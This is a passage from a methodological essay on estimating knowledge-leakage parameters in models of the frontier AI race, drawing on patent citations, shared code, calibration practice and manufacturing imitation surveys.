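Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI inventors rely more on frontier technology from the United States than American inventors do on Chinese technology. American inventors cited Chinese patents more intensively outside the core areas of AI. These findings support a higher β from the United States to China than in the reverse direction, but they probably don't support setting the reverse β to zero. Gan's one-way model leaves out this smaller flow. The data cover patents granted up to 2023, so they mostly reflect work from before the current generation of models.

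*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific papers. It compares the citations between each pair of countries with those in randomised networks, and treats a link as significant if it differs from the random average by at least two standard deviations. This helps an analyst decide which pairs to give their own leakage parameter, but the data cover AI papers from 1990 to 2021, before most of the current race.

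The analyst needs an average β from another source to turn relative citation flows into values of β. Suppose a cost study suggests an average of 0.35, and three equally sized rivals have adjusted citation values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If learning is proportional to citations, their β values are 0.18, 0.35 and 0.53. A fourth rival with a citation value of 3 would get a β of 1.05, which is impossible if β is a fraction, so proportionality can't hold at all citation values. It seems safer to use citations to rank the rivals and to keep the differences between their β values modest.

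### From citing a model to using it

Patent examiners don't add references to AI papers, so those references may be closer than patent citations to what the authors knew. But knowing about a model is different from using it. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) looked at papers that cite language models and counted a paper as an adopter only if the model helped produce its results. Of 108,514 citing papers, 22,504 (21%) met that test, so counting every citation as use would have been wrong for about four papers in five. The study covers scientists using models as tools, and a rival developer studying a model's design might behave differently.

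Shared code is a more direct sign of use than a citation. Türkoğlu checked whether each new language model architecture in the transformers library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, took the code for its three core blocks from an existing model. In 2025, 39 of 48 new architectures took at least two of the three from another model, compared with two of 15 in 2023. Llama was the most common source, supplying 80 of the 288 borrowed blocks in the library.

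Around 2024 the library's maintainers began writing new models as edits of old ones, so some of this increase reflects a change in how they work rather than more leakage from Meta. Türkoğlu's data can't separate this change from real changes in design, much as patent data can't separate better searching from more learning. The code also doesn't show training data or methods, which may matter more to a rival than the architecture does. Even if every borrowed block reflected real learning, 80 out of 288 wouldn't mean that 28% of anyone's capability came from Llama.

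### Knowledge that leaves no citation

A rival can't cite work that the leader hasn't published. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) observes that public transparency has declined in some respects as OpenAI's products have become more sophisticated. The GPT-4 technical report withheld details for competitive and safety reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders know little about how developers build most of the advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan and Klyman (2025) found that companies tend to publish their evaluations of a model's capabilities and risks but reveal much less about their methods. They suggest that the major developers want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

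Developers of open models score above average on that index, but they can release a model's weights without explaining how to make it. Only one of the 40 release reports in Türkoğlu's sample disclosed the mixture of training data, the amount of data and the computing power used.

As publication declines, citations become a worse guide to total leakage. A follower might gain 40 units of research from the leader's papers and 20 from its products and former staff. If the leader halves what it publishes, the gain from papers eventually falls to 20 units and citations may also fall by half, but total leakage falls by only a third, from 60 units to 40. The fall would be smaller still if the follower responded by hiring more of the leader's researchers. Citations would also react late, because rivals would keep citing older papers for some time.

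Some channels never produce citations. *Lens or Prism?* matched companies' patents to surveys of their research laboratories to see how well citations tracked what the companies learned from public research. Citations reflected written knowledge but appeared to miss what passed through private contacts and contracts. They would also miss what an engineer who changes jobs remembers about failed experiments, since there is no document to cite.

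In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. The developer can learn a great deal this way without reading the rival's papers, and it may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. A developer that steals a model's weights has even stronger reasons to keep quiet. Patent law penalises inventors who hide relevant earlier work they know about, but developers can generally leave whatever they like out of a model's release report.

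These gaps can reverse a comparison between followers. If one follower gains 40 units from the leader's papers and 10 from other channels, while a second gains 20 from papers and 60 from distillation, then judging by citations alone, the first appears to learn twice as much from the leader. In fact, the first learns 50 units in total and the second learns 80. The error is likely to be largest for the most valuable knowledge, because a leader has the most reason to keep that knowledge out of its papers.

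### Using citations in a race model

The safest use is to time the published part of leakage. Suppose publication eventually passes on a transferred share λ of the gap. After t years, the share that has arrived is

λ(1 − e^(−dt))

If an analyst estimated from citations or code that d was 2 a year for AI papers, 63% of the eventual effect would arrive within six months. By then, publication would have closed 19% of the gap if λ were 0.3, but only 6% if λ were 0.1. The analyst can use citations to estimate d but not λ, and so would have to run the model with several values of λ. The patent-based estimate of 0.7 is a poor substitute for a d measured on AI papers, because patent citations take three years to peak, several times longer than most measured lags between AI developers.

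A single citation can also help establish the latest date by which a follower learned of a method. If a follower's report cites the leader's method and the follower's released code contains it, the follower had learned of the method by the date of the report, and perhaps much earlier. Such dates for many methods give upper limits on how long learning takes. If followers' code repeatedly contained the leader's methods three months after publication, a race model in which followers need a year to learn of published work would have to change.

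Citations can also help model secrecy, as long as the model separates published leakage from other leakage. With a d of 2, six months after the leader stopped publishing, rivals who follow the literature would still not have seen 37% of its newest published ideas. A model that cut leakage to its new level on the day the papers stopped would therefore overstate how quickly secrecy helps the leader.

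## Fitting several parameters together

Each measurement discussed so far needs at least one other number before we can get a leakage parameter from it. To use a lag, we have to know the follower's independent progress, and to use a cost ratio, we have to know what the follower would have spent alone. If we have several measurements of the same race, we can sometimes use one to supply the number another needs.

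A parameter's value can come from a published estimate, from solving an equation that contains one measurement, or from fitting several parameters to several measurements at once. Importing a published estimate takes minutes and is reasonable if the study estimated the same quantity in a model much like the race model, but such studies are rare for AI. Solving an equation, as in the formulas for cost ratios and lags, reproduces the measurement exactly whatever the other inputs are, so it can't reveal that the model is wrong, and any error in those inputs passes into the parameter.

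Fitting several parameters together makes sense when the analyst has at least as many measurements as unknown parameters, and the measurements depend on those parameters in different ways. Epoch AI's seven-month lag and Raschka's 93 days count as only one measurement, because both depend on φ and h in the same combination. Gan's two targets, a lag and a catch-up time, count as two. But with only two parameters to fit, Gan's model was almost certain to match both targets, and a fit tests a model only when there are more measurements than parameters.

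### Matching moments by simulation

In simple models, the modeller can fit parameters with algebra. A model with random discoveries, release delays and several followers usually has no formula for the average lag, so the modeller fits the parameters by simulating the model and comparing the output with the data. Economists call this the simulated method of moments.

The modeller first chooses the moments. Each unknown parameter must affect at least one moment in a way that changes to the other parameters can't reproduce. For a race model, useful moments might include the average lag, the spread of lags and the speed at which an unusually large gap closes.

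Next, the modeller picks trial values for the parameters, simulates many races and calculates the same moments from the results. The simulation should copy the measurement procedure as well as the race. If the data come from public models, the simulated leader should delay releasing its models, and the modeller should apply the data's rule for ties to the simulated scores. Release delays and tie rules then affect the real and simulated moments equally. Reusing the same random numbers for every set of trial values also helps, because differences between the results then come from the parameters rather than chance.

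The modeller then scores each trial by adding up the squared errors:

score = Σ w × (simulated moment − measured moment)²

The weight w determines how much each moment counts. A common choice is 1 divided by the square of the measurement's standard error, which gives precise measurements more influence. Suppose the measured lag is 7 months with a standard error of 1, and another moment is 12 months with a standard error of 6. If a trial produces 8 and 15 months, the squared errors are 1 and 9. Without weights, the poorly measured moment supplies 90% of the score. With weights, the contributions are 1 and 0.25, so the lag supplies 80%.

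A search program tries new parameter values until the score stops falling. It should be run from several starting points, since it can stop at values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. If very different values score almost equally well, the moments don't identify the parameters.

Finally, the modeller checks the fitted model against moments left out of the fit. Gan's catch-up rate of 10.6% a month implies that if the gap widened unexpectedly, half the extra distance would close in about six and a half months, provided research speeds stayed roughly constant. Gan didn't use that six-and-a-half-month figure to fit the model, so data on how quickly such gaps close would be a real test.

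A model can also fit well when the data that supposedly explain the fit are replaced with noise. Keller (2004) gives an example in *International Technology Diffusion*. The economists Coe and Helpman had found that countries were more productive if they imported from countries that did a lot of research, which suggested that technology spreads through trade. Keller repeated their analysis with random numbers in place of the actual import shares and got similarly strong results, so the actual import patterns had contributed little to the result. An analyst who thinks a follower learns from one particular leader could run a similar check by substituting another leader's release dates.

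### Separating leakage from the follower's own progress

A seven-month lag can't separate φ from h, but the speed at which an unusual gap closes can. In the simplified version of Gan's model, the gap G changes at the rate

g − h − φG

and settles where this is zero. Suppose the leader makes a sudden leap that pushes the gap above its usual level by an amount E. The usual gap already balances g − h, so the only thing left to change E is leakage acting on the extra distance. E therefore shrinks at the rate φE, and after a time t the remaining excess is

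E × e^(−φt)

Half of it is gone when e^(−φt) = 1/2, which gives a half-life of

ln 2/φ

This formula doesn't include the follower's own speed. If the gap is usually seven months and a leap widens it to 11, with a half-life of 12 months it shrinks to nine months after one year and eight after two.

The half-life gives φ, and the lag formula then gives h/g = 1 − φL. If the half-life is 12 months, φ is 0.69 per year. With a lag L of seven months, or 0.58 years, φL is 0.40, so h/g is 0.60 and leakage supplies 40% of the follower's progress. If the half-life is six months, φ is 1.39 per year and h/g falls to 0.19. These half-lives are invented, since nobody seems to have measured one for AI.

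| Half-life of the extra gap | φ per year | h/g, with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| 9 months | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 12 months | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 18 months | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 24 months | 0.35 | 0.80 |

A leader that paused would stay ahead for about nine months in the 12-month case and about 14 months in the six-month case.

With a seven-month lag, the half-life can't be less than 4.9 months, because h would then be negative. If the data showed a half-life of three months, the model or the measurements would have to be wrong. Researchers might be able to measure the half-life using the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026, by tracking how quickly open models make up the extra distance. They would have to average over the sawtooth in the measured lag.

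The calculation assumes that g, h and φ are constant, that the leader's leap is a one-off and that the analyst knows the usual gap. If the follower responds to the leap by working harder, h is no longer constant. Suppose the true φ is 0.69 and the true h/g is 0.60, but the follower raises its own speed to 0.70 of the leader's after falling four months further behind than usual. Half the extra gap then closes in 7.4 months instead of 12. An analyst who assumed that h hadn't changed would get a φ of 1.12 and an h/g of 0.35, mistaking the follower's extra effort for leakage. Data on the follower's spending or computing power during the episode would help catch this error.

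A permanent change is also easy to mistake for a temporary one. If the leader has become permanently faster, the gap moves towards a new, larger level instead of returning to seven months. The analyst would interpret this as a slow recovery and conclude that φ is low.

### Patents and productivity in five countries

Economists have fitted diffusion rates this way in much larger models. *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum, 1994) uses data on France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its model, researchers produce ideas of varying quality, and each idea reaches each country after a random delay. The diffusion rate is 1 divided by the average delay. A country adopts an idea only if it is better than what the country already uses.

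Nobody observes these delays, so Eaton and Kortum inferred them from patents and productivity. Inventors patent an idea abroad only if they expect the patent to be worth its cost. A patent is worth more the sooner the idea will reach that country, so a large number of applications from one country to another suggests fast diffusion. Productivity provides further evidence, because a country that receives ideas quickly will be more productive than one that does equal research but receives them slowly.

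With five countries, there are 25 diffusion rates, including one within each country. Eaton and Kortum reduced these to ten parameters: how fast ideas leave each country, how fast each country takes them in relative to the United States, and a multiplier for ideas that stay at home. Another seven parameters describe research, imitation and the quality of ideas. They fitted all 17 parameters to 35 moments, which were 25 patent flows, five numbers of researchers, four relative productivity levels and the average growth rate. They weighted each patent-flow error one-fifth as much as an error in any other moment, so that the 25 flows wouldn't dominate the fit.

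The fitted diffusion rate from Japan to the United States was 0.02 a year, an average delay of 50 years. From the United States to Japan it was 0.003, a delay of more than 300 years. Even within the United States, the average delay was over 30 years. Eaton and Kortum acknowledged that the delays were long but considered them consistent with studies of individual technologies. The model matched growth and research employment well but patents less well. Japanese inventors filed about 30,000 applications in the United States, but the model predicted 12,000. Patent flows are the most direct evidence of who receives whose ideas, so this misfit is a reason to doubt the individual diffusion rates.

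The published version has very different rates. Eaton and Kortum (1999), in *International technology diffusion*, put the world about two-thirds of the way from complete technological isolation to free trade in ideas, with foreign research about two-thirds as potent as domestic research. According to Keller, the average diffusion rate between countries in that version is 0.088 a year, a delay of about 11 years. The rate within each country is 17.7, a delay of three weeks. The share of growth that comes from a country's own research also changed for most countries:

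| Country | Share of growth from its own research, 1994 version | Share in the 1999 version |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 38% | 11% to 16% |
| France | 22% | 11% to 16% |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 11% to 16% |
| Japan | 65% | about 35% |
| United States | 58% | about 60% |

The American share is almost the same in both versions, but Japan's fell by nearly half. An analyst would have attributed a third of Japan's progress to foreign sources using the 1994 version, and two-thirds using the 1999 version.

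Keller notes that the diffusion rate within countries in Eaton and Kortum (1999) is about 200 times the average rate between them. But Eaton and Kortum fixed the domestic rate at 17.7 instead of estimating it, so the ratio is partly an assumption. If they had fixed it at 5, the ratio would have been 57, but the rest of the model would probably have changed little. Ideas would have spread at home in ten weeks instead of three, a small difference compared with the 11 years they take to spread between countries.

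Keller objects more broadly that when modellers fix some parameters at values from earlier studies, the results are partly simulated, and readers usually can't tell which data or assumptions produced them. In a related model by Giovanni Peri, a country's stock of technology had no significant effect on its productivity. Eaton and Kortum assumed that effect in their equations, so the fit of their model can't be used to test whether it exists.

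The assumptions matter more when the modeller changes a parameter to predict its effect. In the 1994 version, Eaton and Kortum almost cut off the flow of ideas between the United States and the other four countries. World growth fell only from 3.6% to 3.3% a year, but in the long run the other countries became at least ten times as productive as the United States. This prediction depends on the low American diffusion rates, which the published version changed completely.

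Neither set of diffusion rates can serve as φ in an AI race. In Eaton and Kortum's model, an inventor may still own an idea, and profit from it, when it reaches another country, so diffusion includes technology that no rival has copied. The 1994 model has a separate imitation rate, at which a local rival takes over the right to an invention. For unpatented inventions this rate is 0.226 a year, which implies a 20% chance of imitation within a year. It is closer in meaning to the imitation rate m of Aghion and colleagues, although imitation in Eaton and Kortum's model changes who earns the profit without making the country more productive.

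### Leaders and laggards in American industry

Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, used a calibrated model to compare explanations for why US markets have become more concentrated in a few firms and why business dynamism, the rate at which new firms appear and displace old ones, has declined. In the model, each firm competes with a rival and chooses how much to innovate. A firm that has fallen behind also has a fixed chance of closing its whole technology gap with the leader, and this chance is much like m. Of the explanations they compared, Akcigit and Ates concluded that a decline in the flow of knowledge from leaders to laggards was the most important.

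The evidence for that decline comes from several trends together. A much simpler model shows why one trend wouldn't be enough. Suppose each industry has two firms that are either level or one step apart. When they are level, one of them takes the lead at a rate a. When they are apart, the laggard draws level at the rate x + m, where x comes from its own research. In the long run, the share of industries with a leader is

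a/(a + x + m)

If a is 0.10 a year and x and m are both 0.05, half of all industries have a leader. The share rises to 67% if m falls to zero, but also if leakage stays the same and a doubles to 0.20 because firms have become better at pulling ahead. We therefore can't tell from concentration alone whether leakage fell or firms got better at pulling ahead.

Turnover can distinguish a fall in leakage, m, from a rise in a. Initially, laggards draw level in 5% of all industries each year. That share falls to 3.3% if m drops to zero and rises to 6.7% if a doubles. Only the fall in leakage both raises concentration and lowers turnover.

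Even these two moments can't separate m from x. If laggards had given up on research while leakage stayed at 0.05, x would be zero and both moments would be the same as when m is zero. The analyst would need a third moment, such as how much laggards spend on research. An AI race model with random catch-up has the same problem, so the analyst should combine data on how often followers draw level with data on their computing power and staff.

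Different models can fit the same trends, so a model that matches them may still be wrong. *Mind the Knowledge Gap!* (Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco, 2023) reproduced most of the same trends with an agent-based model, which simulates many firms that follow set rules. The size of a fitted diffusion parameter also depends on the model around it. Akcigit and Ates's parameter describes catch-up between firms across the American economy, so its value is weak evidence of how fast one AI developer copies another. Their method of comparing explanations by the combination of trends each one produces is more useful.

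### Whether an estimate can move between models

Calibration became popular in economics after Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used it in 1982 to study business cycles. *Micro Data and General Equilibrium Models* (Browning, Hansen and Heckman, 1999) describes two ways calibrators set parameters. They choose some so that the model's steady state matches long-run averages in the data, as an analyst does when fitting φ to an average lag. They take others from studies of individual people or firms, as an analyst does when taking β from Mansfield's cost ratios.

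Hansen and Heckman (1996), in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, objected to the second input. They doubted that small-scale studies offered a ready supply of estimates that would fit into models of a whole economy. Each such study has its own model, which determines what is held fixed and what the estimates mean, so a parameter with the same name in another model can be a different quantity. Browning and colleagues examined this mismatch for two standard models of the economy.

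Using Eaton and Kortum's 0.088 as φ in a race model with a seven-month lag would imply that the follower would move at 95% of the leader's speed without any leakage, and that half of an unusual gap would take almost eight years to close. The number has the right units, and the model would run without any sign of trouble, but these results would be misleading because 0.088 describes how ideas spread through the economies of countries in the 1980s.

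Defenders of calibration reply that theory has to guide measurement. In *Quantitative Macroeconomics*, Wang (2024) writes that researchers using conventional estimation take the data as given and look for the economic world most likely to have produced them, whereas in calibration the theory helps determine which data are appropriate. For example, the race model determines whether the cost of a factory belongs in an imitation cost ratio. Wang regards the two approaches as complementary and cites Hansen and Heckman's article in support.

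Calibration also has practical advantages. Researchers can use a complete model to predict the effects of an untried policy, which Keller considers crucial for policy analysis. They can't easily use a regression on past lags to predict what would happen if the leader paused for the first time. AI has also had only a few leading developers over a few years, so estimating every parameter statistically would probably produce ranges too wide to use.

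This defends building a complete model and choosing data to suit it, but it doesn't justify borrowing a number from a model with different assumptions. Hansen and Heckman would have kept calibration and wanted modellers to report routinely how uncertain their parameters are and how much the results depend on the specification. They also thought that calibration could show empirical researchers which missing numbers matter most. In the AI case, the half-life of an unusual gap would rank high among these. *Facts and Artifacts* describes a school of macroeconomics divided into calibrators and estimators, who disagreed about how models relate to reality as well as about technique.

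### Finding the measurement behind an estimate

When a modeller fits several parameters at once, every moment can affect every parameter. In *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) proposed a measure of how much each estimate would change if each moment changed slightly. A reader who thinks that one moment is biased can then work out, without running the model again, roughly how far the estimates would move.

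To calculate it, the modeller needs two tables of numbers. D records how much each simulated moment changes when each parameter rises slightly, and W holds the weights from the fit. In matrix notation, the sensitivity is

(D′WD)⁻¹D′W

where D′ is D with its rows and columns swapped. The modeller already has W and can get D by running the simulation a few more times, so the extra cost is negligible even for complex models. If there are exactly as many moments as parameters, the weights drop out and the sensitivity is just the inverse of D.

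In the two-unknown example, with a lag of seven months and a half-life of 12, the sensitivities are:

| One extra month in | Change in φ (per year) | Change in h/g |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 0 | −0.058 |
| Half-life | −0.058 | +0.034 |

The lag has no effect on φ. If leaders hold back their models and the true lag is ten months, φ stays at 0.69 and h/g falls by three times 0.058, from 0.60 to 0.42. An argument about φ in this model should therefore focus on the half-life, even though the lag is much easier to measure.

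The measure is more informative when there are more moments than parameters. Suppose the analyst adds a third moment, an expert's estimate that leakage supplies 80% of the follower's progress, and treats the expert's margin of ten percentage points as a standard error. The other two moments are still a lag of seven months, with a standard error of one month, and a half-life of 12 months, with a standard error of six. The best fit then has a φ of 1.32 and an h/g of 0.21, compared with 0.69 and 0.60 without the expert's estimate.

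The lag and the leakage share fit closely, and the predicted half-life of 6.3 months is within one standard error of the measured 12. Despite this agreement with all three pieces of evidence, the φ estimate of 1.32 depends mostly on the expert's opinion, because the analyst treated that opinion as precise. If the expert had said 60% instead of 80%, φ would have been 0.99, while a measured half-life of nine months instead of 12 would have changed it only to 1.35. Doubling or tripling the standard error on the expert's opinion would be a sensible check.

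Andrews and colleagues call their measure local, meaning that it is accurate for small changes. In the two-moment version, cutting the half-life from 12 months to six should raise φ by 0.35 according to the sensitivity table, but the actual increase is 0.69. The analyst should refit the model when the error is that large.

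## Judging whether estimates from other industries apply to frontier AI

A fitted AI race model needs some numbers that nobody has measured, so analysts may borrow estimates from studies of drugs, chemicals or machinery. Borrowing makes sense if the same factors determine the cost of copying in AI and in the source industry, or if the analyst can correct for the differences.

The analyst lists what determined imitation in the source industry and compares each factor with frontier AI. If there is evidence of how much a difference matters, the analyst adjusts the estimate by that amount. If the evidence shows only the direction of the effect, the analyst extends the range on that side. If the direction is unknown, the analyst extends it on both sides. Finally, the analyst widens the range again because AI is a new industry, and any one industry can be far from the average.

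A borrowed spillover coefficient already combines several determinants. Bae (2016), in *R&D Spillovers with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, writes the share of a rival's research that a firm can use as

leak rate × technological closeness × absorptive capacity

The leak rate is the share of results that escapes, closeness is how similar the two firms' technologies are, and absorptive capacity is the fraction of available knowledge the recipient can use. If these are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, their product, β, is 0.34. If AI had half that leak rate, a closeness of 0.95 and the same absorptive capacity, its β would be 0.20. If a study reports only β, the analyst can't tell which of the three would differ in AI and needs other evidence about each.

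### Comparing the barriers to copying

The table gives the likely error in β if an analyst uses an estimate from manufacturing without adjusting it.

| Feature | Likely error in β for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Patents | Too low, especially if the estimate comes from drugs |
| Regulatory approval | Too low if the estimate comes from drugs |
| Secrecy | Unknown |
| Reverse engineering | Too high for models whose weights are private |
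| Access through a public interface | Too low, by an unknown amount |
| Staff movement | Unknown, and different for each pair of developers |
| Tacit skill | Unknown |
| Computing needs | Too high if the cost ratio covers all costs |

Much of the evidence comes from *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987), which surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated ways of protecting and copying innovations from 1 to 7, and estimated the cost of duplicating a competitor's innovation as a percentage of the innovator's research cost. Their answers are informed opinions rather than accounting data, and a rating of 5 can't be converted into a share. The cost estimates are more useful because they can go into the formulas for β.

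Managers in the drug industry rated product patents 6.5 out of 7 for preventing duplication, while those in computers rated them 3.4. Levin and colleagues calculated that patents raised the cost of copying a new drug by 40 percentage points, compared with 7 to 15 points for major electronics products. For a race without patent enforcement, the analyst can use the figures for unpatented innovations. The survey results list how many industries had a median answer in each cost range. Using the values Levin and colleagues assigned to these ranges, the average cost ratio is 0.93 for major patented products and 0.71 for major unpatented ones. If spending leaks, β is 0.07 for the patented products and 0.29 for the unpatented ones.

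When the innovator and the imitator both have to pay for regulatory approval, that cost makes leakage look smaller than it is, just as the cost of factories does. Frontier AI developers don't need any comparable approval, so the analyst should subtract the cost of approval from both firms' totals.

Correcting for secrecy is harder. Managers considered secrecy more effective than patents for protecting new processes but less effective for new products. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because firms have to show their products to customers but can keep their processes to themselves. An AI model is a product, but its training data and methods are more like a process. Whether we treat it as a product or a process hardly affects the cost ratio, which averages 0.72 for major unpatented processes. We don't know whether AI developers keep secrets better than the average manufacturer did.

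Reverse engineering was the second most effective way to learn about a rival's product, after independent research. A customer can take a machine apart, but a model with private weights runs on the developer's computers, so the customer sees only its answers.

A rival can train its own model on a frontier model's answers, a channel that estimates from manufacturing don't include. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much capability the developers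 gained, so the analyst can raise the upper end of the range for β but has little basis for choosing a new central value.

The importance of staff movement varied widely between industries. The bottom fifth of industries rated hiring a rival's researchers 2.8 or lower as a way to learn about new products, and the top fifth rated it 5.0 or higher. In a group of 43 industries, hiring, conversations and technical meetings were the most important sources of knowledge about rivals' processes. That group may be a better comparison for AI developers in the same city than for an American and a Chinese developer.

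Movement of people matters more when knowledge is tacit, meaning held as skill rather than written down. Much AI knowledge is recorded in papers and code, but some engineering experience is not, and it's unclear whether the mixture is more or less tacit than in chemicals. Complexity can also protect an innovation without patents or secrecy. Guided missiles were very expensive to duplicate despite weak patent protection, which Levin and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reverse engineering complex products. If frontier training is similarly complex, an average from manufacturing will overstate leakage.

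A follower that knows how to train a model still has to pay for computing. If computing is a larger share of total cost in AI than factories were in Mansfield's industries, AI's total cost ratio will be closer to 1. Export controls that make chips more expensive for the follower could push the ratio above 1, even if the follower knows everything the leader knows.

### A close rival and a distant one

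Levin and colleagues also asked how many firms could duplicate a major innovation, and the most common answer was three to five. A measured cost ratio may describe those firms well, but a race model can include others that would struggle to copy the innovation at all.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal wrote an equation for this in 1989. In their model, a firm's research is worth

x + γ(x)(βR + T)

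where x is its own research, R is its rivals' research, β is the share of that research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. The term γ(x) is the firm's absorptive capacity, a fraction between 0 and 1 that rises with its own research. As Cohen and Levinthal (1990) explain in *Absorptive capacity*, firms can't take in outside knowledge passively. They expect a firm's own research to matter most for learning when a field moves quickly, builds on its earlier findings and doesn't write everything down. Frontier AI seems to fit that description, which is a reason to expect large differences between followers.

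To see how large, we need a formula for the share that a follower can use. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, uses one that, if nothing arrives without effort, is

ax / (1 + ax)

where a measures how much a firm's research helps it learn. Suppose the leader does 100 units of research and a is 0.02. A close rival that does 50 units can use half of the leader's research, so it has the equivalent of 100 units. A distant rival that does 5 units can use only 9%, so it has the equivalent of 14.

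The average of those two shares is about 0.30. An analyst who used that as β for both rivals would estimate 80 units for the close rival and 35 for the distant one, which is two and a half times the distant rival's correct total of 14. The analyst would also miss how much the distant rival would gain from a small increase in effort. If it raised its own research from 5 units to 10, its total would rise from 14 to 27.

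Leahy and Neary criticise Cohen and Levinthal's equation because it makes absorptive capacity, the share of the leader's research that a follower can use, depend only on the follower's own research. For example, a follower that does 25 units of research might be able to use a third of the leader's 100. If the leader doubles its research to 200, the amount the follower can use also doubles, from 33 units to 67. Leahy and Neary discuss an alternative by Kamien and Zang, in which the share depends on the ratio between the two firms' research. With one plausible setting, the amount the follower can use would rise only from 25 units to 35. An analyst who expects AI to speed up the leader's research should try both equations, because under the original the amount the follower can use grows in proportion to the leader's research.

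A catch-up rate can also depend on how far behind the follower is. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe two opposing effects between countries. A country that is far behind has more to copy, so it advances further each time it succeeds. But it also needs more skilled workers to succeed, and may succeed less often.

Suppose φ is 20% a month minus one percentage point for each month of the gap. The leader makes one month of progress per month, and the follower would make 0.16 alone. At a gap of six months, φ is 14% and leakage supplies the other 0.84, so the follower keeps pace. The follower also keeps pace at 14 months, where φ is 6%. After a small disturbance, a follower at six months tends to return to that gap. But a follower that slips beyond 14 months gets less and less from the leader and keeps falling back. An analyst who measured 14% at six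 months and applied it to a follower 16 months behind would predict rapid catch-up for a developer that was falling further behind.

The evidence for absorptive capacity is disputed. Tests usually find that large research spenders gain more from rivals' research, but a firm that does half of an industry's research shouldn't have much to learn from firms that each do 5%. *R&D/Returns Causality* proposes that some firms are better at research and spend more because of it. Once the analysis allows for differences between firms, a firm's own spending has no effect on how much it gains from others.

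Both accounts support separate coefficients for different rivals, but they predict different results when a follower's budget changes. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, cutting the close rival's research from 50 units to 25 also cuts what it can absorb, and its total falls from 100 to 58. If its ability to learn is fixed, the total falls only to 75.

### Which innovations the studies covered

Mansfield's sample of newly introduced products leaves out failed projects and anything a firm kept for its own use. Rivals can't buy or query an AI system that a developer uses only internally, so an estimate based on products probably overstates how easily such systems leak. Leaving out failures has the opposite effect, since a rival that hears about a failed approach can avoid spending money on it.

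The products firms launch also tend to be valuable, which gives rivals more reason to copy them quickly. Levin and colleagues mention evidence that firms in some industries can save time by spending more, so a sample of valuable innovations could have unusually short lags and unusually high cost ratios. This matters less when the AI results in question are equally valuable.

Imitators save proportionally less on major innovations than on typical ones. For unpatented products, the survey's average cost ratio is 0.71 for major innovations and 0.52 for typical ones. If spending leaks, the corresponding values of β are 0.29 and 0.48. A race model that tracks frontier capabilities should use the lower β, because the estimate for typical innovations would exaggerate how much a rival saves on the results that decide the race.

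The survey also excluded companies without publicly traded securities, so it includes few start-ups. Some AI developers began as small private companies, and it's unclear which way the exclusion biases the comparison.

### An average industry and a new one

After making these adjustments, the analyst has a central estimate and needs a range around it. Suppose ten industries have an average cost ratio of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between them. These numbers are invented. An approximate 95% interval for the average is

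0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.25 × √(1/10)

or 0.50 to 0.80. It describes how well we know the average of industries like these. But AI is one industry, and its own ratio could be well above or below the average. The interval for one new industry is

0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.25 × √(1 + 1/10)

or 0.14 to 1.16. The 1 under the square root represents the new industry's own departure from the average, and the 1/10 represents our uncertainty about the average itself. If spending leaks, β could then be anything from zero to 0.86, while the interval for the average would have suggested 0.20 to 0.50. With only ten industries, a statistician would replace 1.96 with 2.26, which widens the range for a new industry to between 0.06 and 1.24.

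Adding more industries narrows the interval for the average but barely narrows the interval for a new industry. The survey's median answers for major unpatented products come from 127 industries and also have a standard deviation of about 0.25. The interval for their average is only 0.67 to 0.75, but the interval for a new industry is 0.22 to 1.20, nearly as wide as the one from ten industries.

Some of that spread is measurement error. Levin and colleagues noticed that industries with one or two respondents tended to have extreme results. If we return to the ten invented industries and suppose that each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the true standard deviation between industries is

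√(0.25² − 0.15²) = 0.20

and the interval for a new industry narrows to between 0.23 and 1.07. An analyst who skips this correction will make the range too wide. On the other hand, this interval is for AI's average cost ratio. Individual AI results will vary around that average, so a model of one particular breakthrough needs a wider range.

All of these intervals treat AI as another draw from the same group. This is reasonable only if the analyst, before looking at any AI data, has no reason to expect AI to be near one end of the group. But there are several reasons to expect that, including the lack of patents, the public interface and the speed of imitation. In 104 of the 129 industries with answers about time, the median manager thought that duplicating a major unpatented product would take more than a year or wasn't possible in time to matter. Most measured AI lags are between two and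 eight months, which would put AI among the fastest fifth of these industries.

Imitation cost ratios may be easier to transfer to AI than imitation times. In the survey, managers within the same industry disagreed so much about costs that the differences between industries weren't significant at the 1% level. Differences in time were significant at that level in all but one category. Because imitation time varies more clearly by industry, a typical manufacturing time of one to three years is a poor guide to AI. Analysts also have direct measurements of AI lags, so they have little reason to borrow an estimate from another industry.

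It seems best to treat AI as a draw from the group of industries studied, after adjusting for known differences, and to keep the full range of estimates. Narrowing the range would need evidence that AI resembles a particular part of the group, such as industries with complex products and weak patents.

### When policies change leakage

An estimate that is accurate for AI today can become inaccurate when policy changes. If a leader publishes less or a government restricts chips, the follower's situation changes, which may change the leakage parameter.

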